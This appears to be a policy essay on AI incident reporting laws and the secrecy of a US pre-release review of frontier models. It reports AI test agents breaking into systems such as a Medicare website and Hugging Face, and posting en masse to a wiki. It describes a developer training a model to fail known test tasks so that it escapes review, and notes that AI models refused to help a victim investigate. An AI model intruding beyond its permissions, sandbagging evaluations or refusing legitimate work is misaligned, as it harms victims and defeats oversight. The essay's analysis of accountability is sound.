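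General cyber laws mostly require the victim to report an incident. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would also do this, giving operators 24 hours to report. Such laws work when the victim can see the damage, but Services Australia didn't know about its breach and so couldn't report it. A legal deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt response either. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarised an audit that found the agency processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025.

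### Hugging Face and the other test incidents

Hugging Face itself detected the July attack on its systems and disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's incident report. During those four days, Hugging Face was investigating an unknown attacker. The two companies could compare records once OpenAI had identified itself.

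Within weeks, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face breach, Stan (2026) reported on 4 August in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*. California opened a formal investigation in September. Its subpoena to OpenAI also covers other incidents and risks involving the company's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, and that it had notified affected organisations and published its findings.

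Other developers found their incidents later. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations in tests going back to April, and Meta disclosed its case in August. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that both companies and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened. A Google model reportedly entered three companies' systems during a test in May. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* calls the Google case the first known of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest apparently happened a month before. It is unclear when these developers told the affected organisations, or whether any authority acted on the Meta and Google cases.

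OpenAI also made a disputed decision not to disclose that its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. Reuters revealed in September that the company's leaders had known about the posts for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, meaning that a model departs from its intended goals or instructions, rather than as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the case didn't fit neatly into any of the European code's categories either. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company has acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties reported them.

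On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed deadline, and the Medicare breach would almost certainly have been one of these. The scheme therefore sets its firmest deadlines for the incidents in which delay does the least harm. OpenAI launched it six days after emailing Services Australia, and didn't include the Medicare breach among the six cases it published that day.

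### New channels in Washington and with Beijing

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). At the time, the Medicare breach was less than a week old and nobody had noticed it. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would designate the most capable models, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* says that developers could file an incomplete first report and add to it later. That would address Kwon's reason for waiting. Fines could reach $2 million, according to InternetUA's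 *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026).

The bill, which does not appear to have become law, covers models that evade human oversight, theft of model weights, and capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. An accidental intrusion into an ordinary company's network might fall outside that list unless the agent had also evaded its controls. Moran's summary mentions sharing reports with American intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but not with the victim or a foreign government. If applied to the Medicare breach, the bill would have required a report to the US government by 19 August, but the Australian government might still not have been told.

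*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure rules. The FTC already has an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, which a senior official confirmed on 30 September. Reuters called the inquiry the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The agency can demand documents that a company would never volunteer, so it may find incidents that companies have left out of their own accounts. But it investigates after the event and focuses on the danger to consumers, so a hospital with an agent in its network would still need someone to call it that day.

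After President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up their own channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, Axios reported. The governments have published little about what counts as an incident or how quickly one side must tell the other, and there appear to be no public reports of the channel's use. It could be valuable in a case like Medicare. If an American company's test agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the NSA, and a prompt explanation could prevent retaliation. But they would have to believe the explanation, and the United States could give the same one to cover a real intelligence operation. Sharing the agent's logs would make a true explanation more convincing but would also reveal a good deal about the model.

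### Private notice and public reports

Developers have some good reasons to report incidents privately first. An early account may be wrong, and a public one may draw attackers to a weakness that the owner hasn't fixed. Developers also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, but those worries give them a reason never to disclose an incident.

Victims, too, usually want to be told first and in private, and they can be as keen as developers to avoid embarrassment. On 18 September, Services Australia's security chief, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. He had a practical reason, since his staff were still checking the company's account against their own logs. But the website had been offline for three days, so publication could no longer help anyone attack it, and a briefing for the minister had flagged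 the likely media interest.

Companies tell intelligence agencies more when their reports are confidential. Australia already limits how the ASD and the National Cyber Security Coordinator can use what companies tell them about cyber incidents, so that regulators don't use a request for help as evidence against the company. The rapid review suggested similar protection for AI incidents. Similarly, in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. However, a developer could report an incident quickly to escape responsibility for careless testing. A sensible law would protect the report but leave the company liable for what investigators prove from other evidence.

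The planned criminal offence would slow reporting, because the threat of prosecution would lead lawyers to check every word of a notice before it went out. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Guardian that executives needed to face criminal liability because AI companies were too rich for fines to matter, Bot Mutiny reported. He is probably right about fines. Australia could reduce the conflict between criminal liability and prompt reporting by punishing late notice more severely than an accidental breach reported at once.

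When incidents are reported privately, the public has to rely on officials and companies that both have an interest in keeping them quiet. The European reports aren't public, and California will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. Without some publication, outsiders can't tell whether incidents are becoming more common or whether a developer keeps making the same mistake. Other organisations can't check their own systems for the weakness that caused an incident.

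A developer could make the two kinds of report in sequence. It could have 72 hours from discovery to tell the system's owner and the national cyber agency what it knows, even if that is little more than a time and an address. It could then publish a summary once the owner has fixed the weakness, or after 30 days at the latest unless the agency gives a written reason for delay. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, and the public by mid-September. The duty to tell the owner should cover any unauthorised access to someone else's system, because the owner can judge better than the developer how serious it is. Regulators could set a higher threshold for reports to themselves, so that they don't miss the few serious incidents among hundreds of trivial ones.

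A reporting deadline that starts on discovery would still not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, and it could reward developers for not looking. The NCSC said in August that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough, and OpenAI's 48-hour warning to New South Wales suggests that real-time monitoring makes a large difference. A reporting law could therefore require developers to monitor every agent that can reach the internet, and start the deadline when a reasonable monitoring system would have detected the incident.

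## Holding a secret review to account

On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that its framework for reviewing frontier models before release was complete. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), officials told a handful of technology companies the next day that they wouldn't publish it, though they also planned a public event to promote it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted in September that neither the agencies nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether they had taken part. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a review was careful.

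### The unpublished framework

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to release the framework. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), led the letter. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but said the government still had to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). CDT's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law.

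On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records, subject to nine exemptions. It sued on 1 September over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Protect Democracy (2026) argued in its complaint that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review.

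The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied on 30 October for itself and three other agencies. It withheld all 30 records it found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
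| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government's index of these records lists 28 messages, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. Officials were therefore clearing organisations more than a month before they finished the framework, and they apparently treated at least one model as covered. ONCD said the names came from confidential customer lists it had received. If the lists came from the developers, a rural hospital that isn't already a customer of a large AI company may never be considered.

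Some of the grounds for withholding the framework look weak. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the benchmark and thresholds were classified but the framework wasn't. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official directs them to do so for that particular document. The exemption for internal deliberations also fits poorly with a finished policy that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped edit.

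FOIA also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. ONCD said none of the 60 pages contained such a part. That is hard to believe, since the framework presumably repeats some of the public executive order. But judges usually defer to officials about what would harm national security. If the judge accepts that releasing any of the framework would do so, ONCD's weaker grounds for withholding it won't matter. No court appears to have ruled on the exemptions by early December.

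### What could stay secret

A review has several parts, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others.

| Part of the review | What publication could give an attacker | What secrecy hides from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Working methods of attack, and perhaps flaws known to the NSA | Whether the tasks are realistic and free of errors |
| Thresholds | A rough idea of which skills worry the government | Which models need a review, and whether similar models get the same treatment |
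| Procedure | Very little | Who decides, how long they have and whether a developer can object |
| Participants | A list of organisations from which to steal access to a new model | Whether officials favour some companies or overlook those most in need |
| Results | Which models are most useful for an attack | Whether a model on sale is dangerous, and whether testers missed something |
| Reasons for a decision | Possibly the details of an unfixed weakness | Whether officials relied on evidence or on politics |

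The case for secrecy is strongest for test tasks, because a developer that knows them can manipulate the result. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks, a model counts as covered if it solves 60% of them, and a new model solves 130, or 65%. If the developer learned 20 of the tasks and trained the model to fail them, the model would solve about 13 fewer. Its score would fall to about 58.5% and it would avoid the review, although its skills elsewhere would be unchanged.

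The government could say publicly that the review covers models able to take over a defended company network without human help, while keeping the exact threshold score and the test tasks secret. Attackers would learn little from this, since AISI already publishes how models perform on such networks.

Publishing the names of trusted partners could help someone steal the model, because a small utility with early access may be easier to break into than the developer. But that risk mostly ends when the model goes on sale. Officials could publish the selection criteria immediately and the names after the model goes on sale, leaving out any organisation whose involvement would reveal something sensitive.

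Results also become less sensitive over time, but they are harder to make anonymous because there are so few frontier developers. A report that the government reviewed one model in August would have pointed to OpenAI's Astra, though it would have revealed nothing new, because Sam Altman had already confirmed the review.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

ONCD told Protect Democracy that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It didn't explain how, but there are plausible ways. If the NSA based a test on a method it had seen a foreign agency use, that agency could learn from the published test that it was being watched. Companies might also share less about an unreleased model if competitors could read the review.

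Most critics accept part of the case for secrecy. De Mooy, the policy consultant, wrote that some technical detail should be classified, and Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* said secrecy might be justified for some details. Critics object to the lack of public criteria, outside checks and any way to challenge a decision. Biometric Update also asked whether the threshold reflected any threats besides those intelligence agencies prioritise.

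Another objection is that secrecy favours large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites as its main evidence that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A White House official said the administration was engaging with "many more" partners than the three companies that edited the draft, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October two Democratic senators asked about industry's influence on the framework.

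Governments normally consult the companies they plan to review, because those companies know the technology. But agencies usually publish a draft so that competitors and critics can comment too. Nobody has shown that the three companies' edits gave them an advantage, but outsiders cannot rule it out without seeing the drafts.

Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argued that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the export order against Anthropic. They also noted that the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. The rise in share price could have other causes, and the second example is more about overcautious safeguards than secrecy. The senators' broader point is stronger, because a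 bank that can't predict when the government might restrict a model has good reason not to depend on it.

The executive order gives agencies no power to choose which companies can release their products, so they would have to rely on other laws, such as export controls. Some critics have overstated the government's power. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, said the executive branch was now making that choice.

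### Three precedents

#### Export controls

The American government publishes many of the technical limits in its export rules. For example, stricter rules have long applied to encryption products with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. A company that isn't sure which rules cover its product can ask the Commerce Department to classify it. If the department plans to refuse an export licence, it normally gives its reasons and lets the applicant respond. The applicant can appeal a refusal within the department.

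A published limit also shows companies how to stay just below it. After the United States restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia made a version for China with slower connections between chips, which put it under the limit. The department tightened the rule a year later. The AI review would have the same problem if it used a published limit on computing power. The problem would be less serious with a limit on cyber skills, because a developer that genuinely made its model worse at hacking would have reduced the danger.

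Under the export rules, the department can also restrict a particular company's products by private letter, and its directive to Anthropic came in a letter too. The precedent shows that the government can publish limits while protecting its methods, but also that it can still make decisions in secret after publishing them.

#### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain's closest precedent began in 2010, when the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this arrangement as self-policing, and the government set up an oversight board the following year. The head of the NCSC later chaired the board, which included officials, telecoms companies and Huawei.

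The board published seven annual reports between 2015 and 2021. In the 2019 report, it said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. It described poor software engineering in some detail, including one product that contained 70 full copies of the same encryption library, in four versions. It also said the NCSC didn't believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. The board left out the details an attacker would need to exploit particular flaws. The centre gave those details privately to Huawei and the phone networks.

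Readers could see that the evaluators had found serious problems and that Huawei was slow to fix them. An outside accounting firm also checked each year whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The AI review could copy most of this by having a board read the classified work and publish its judgement. But an annual report would be too slow for models that last only months. The board's chair should come from outside the NSA, since the main worry in the American case is the agency's own judgement.

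#### The charter for equities decisions

The American process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws was secret when it began in 2010. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the rules in 2014 and received a redacted version the next year. The White House published the full charter in 2017. Officials don't appear to have reported losing any intelligence as a result.

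This is the best precedent for releasing the AI framework, because it involves the NSA and secrets at least as sensitive as a benchmark. It is a weaker precedent for accountability, because the public can read the rules but can't check how officials apply them without a count of the flaws the government keeps secret. The AI review would need both a public procedure and public figures for every outcome.

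### Who can look behind the secrecy

#### Congress and Parliament

The intelligence committees of Congress can see classified work, and the law requires the President to keep them informed of intelligence activities, though officials could argue that testing a company's product isn't one. Members can't publicly repeat what they learn in secret, and the minority party usually can't issue a subpoena alone. The five senators who wrote in August included the vice chair of the Senate committee (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). He may have received classified briefings, but his public letter suggests that they hadn't answered his questions.

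The senators asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, which is a sensible way to divide the material. They also asked how officials record any changes they request to a model. If an official requests a change by telephone and nobody writes it down, no committee or court can review it later.

In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, but the prime minister can keep sensitive material out of the committee's reports. AISI belongs to a civilian department, so an ordinary parliamentary committee can question it, though that committee usually can't see secret material.

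#### Inspectors general

An inspector general audits a government body from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The NSA's inspector general has access to classified records. The Defense Secretary or the Director of National Intelligence can block an investigation on national security grounds, but has to tell Congress.

The bigger difficulty is that several bodies share the work. The NSA's inspector general could examine the benchmark, and those at the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security could examine their own departments. But ONCD, which holds the messages about trusted partners, is part of the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. Favouritism in choosing partners would therefore be harder to investigate than a mistake in a test. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, which may discourage others from starting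 politically awkward inquiries.

#### Courts

A judge can read a secret document privately and order the government to release it. Courts can also examine officials' motives, as two did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic had public statements and a formal designation to challenge. A company left off a secret list of trusted partners might never find out that officials had considered it.

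FOIA cases are also slow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall wrote that the backlog of requests had reached a record in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can finish more than doubles in that time. A Cato Institute researcher requested a legal analysis about digital currency in November 2022, sued in April 2026 and announced the case's dismissal that November, according to the institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026). Protect Democracy received an index within 84 days of its request, but it still doesn't have the framework.

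#### Auditors and civilian testers

The external auditors and board committees required by the White House accord will examine the companies, not the government. CNA reported that the companies aim to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors and committees may not see the NSA's tests or know why officials approved one trusted partner and rejected another. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the related point that a bank's outside auditors need to understand how regulators define a violation.

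The government's civilian testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), could provide a second opinion, but its independence is in doubt. Two former officials said it had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Supporters of the change thought it might bring the centre more influence and money. More money would help, since the centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But closer White House supervision would make it a weaker check on decisions that the White House helps to make.

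### Proposals for reform

The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess the government's evaluation standards. It names MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The proposal follows the model of FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services, in which outside assessors test a product before officials authorise it. The Federation admits that this would take extra time and money, but expects both to be manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts.

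This would address the risk of unnoticed errors better than any other proposal here. It would help less if a developer wanted to appeal or if the public never saw the assessor's findings. The government could inform the public by letting the assessor publish a short statement after each release, saying whether the tests were sound and whether officials had corrected any faults. The Federation's other main proposal is for NIST to write public criteria for trusted partners, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

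De Mooy's proposals concentrate on the decision. Each review would end in one of five outcomes:

- release;
- release with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a short delay while testers gather more evidence;
- restriction under a named law.

The developer would receive written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different government authority. If the government failed to publish its yearly figures, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and the review could eventually lapse unless Congress renewed it. The possibility of a lapse would give officials a reason to report, but ending the reviews could leave the country less safe. A safer version would suspend only the government's say over trusted partners until it published the figures.

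The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. De Mooy describes it as an attempt to fill the accountability gap left by the executive order. The bill would use a public threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, so developers would know in advance whether it applied to them. But the duties she lists concern frontier systems and don't clearly require the NSA to explain its decisions. Unless the bill also covers the government's review, it could make developers more open while the benchmark and the choice of partners stay secret.

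In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested choosing developers for review instead of individual models. The government could then publish a list of covered companies without revealing a threshold for cyber skills. This would also make it harder for a developer to avoid review through a series of small updates. But officials might miss a strong model from an unlisted company, so they would still need a way to add developers quickly.

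### A checklist for judging a review

In August, The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a nonprofit that De Mooy advises, published five questions for judging a government review. They cover what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who gets access, how a developer can object, and what the public will learn. The table adds checks on independence, equal treatment and legal authority, and applies the full list to what was publicly known about the American framework in early December.

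| Question | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can a developer predict whether its model is covered? | Partly | It can ask the government, but has no public threshold to check first |
| Is there a time limit, with a clear result when it ends? | Partly | Access is limited to 30 days before release to partners, but the GPT-5.6 case left unclear when a review starts |
| Are the criteria for early access public? | No | The order contains none, and the government withheld its messages about partners |
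| Can a developer get written reasons and appeal? | No | The order provides for neither |
| Does an independent body check the tests? | No public evidence | Other agencies are involved, but no outside assessor is known to have a role |
| Do all developers receive the same information? | No | Officials briefed selected companies |
| Has the government published its legal authority? | Partly | The order is public, but the government withheld the record it cited on this point |
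| Does the public receive results or yearly figures? | No | Neither the agencies nor the companies have to publish any |

The unpublished framework may contain an appeals process, an outside assessor or clearer time limits, and the review would then be better than these results suggest. But developers that officials haven't briefed wouldn't know about an appeals process and so couldn't use it. The White House could fix several of the failures by publishing the procedure, the criteria for partners and its legal reasoning, with any technical thresholds blacked out. Setting up an independent assessor and a workable appeal would take longer, because the government would have to find people with both the necessary clearances and enough independence from the NSA.
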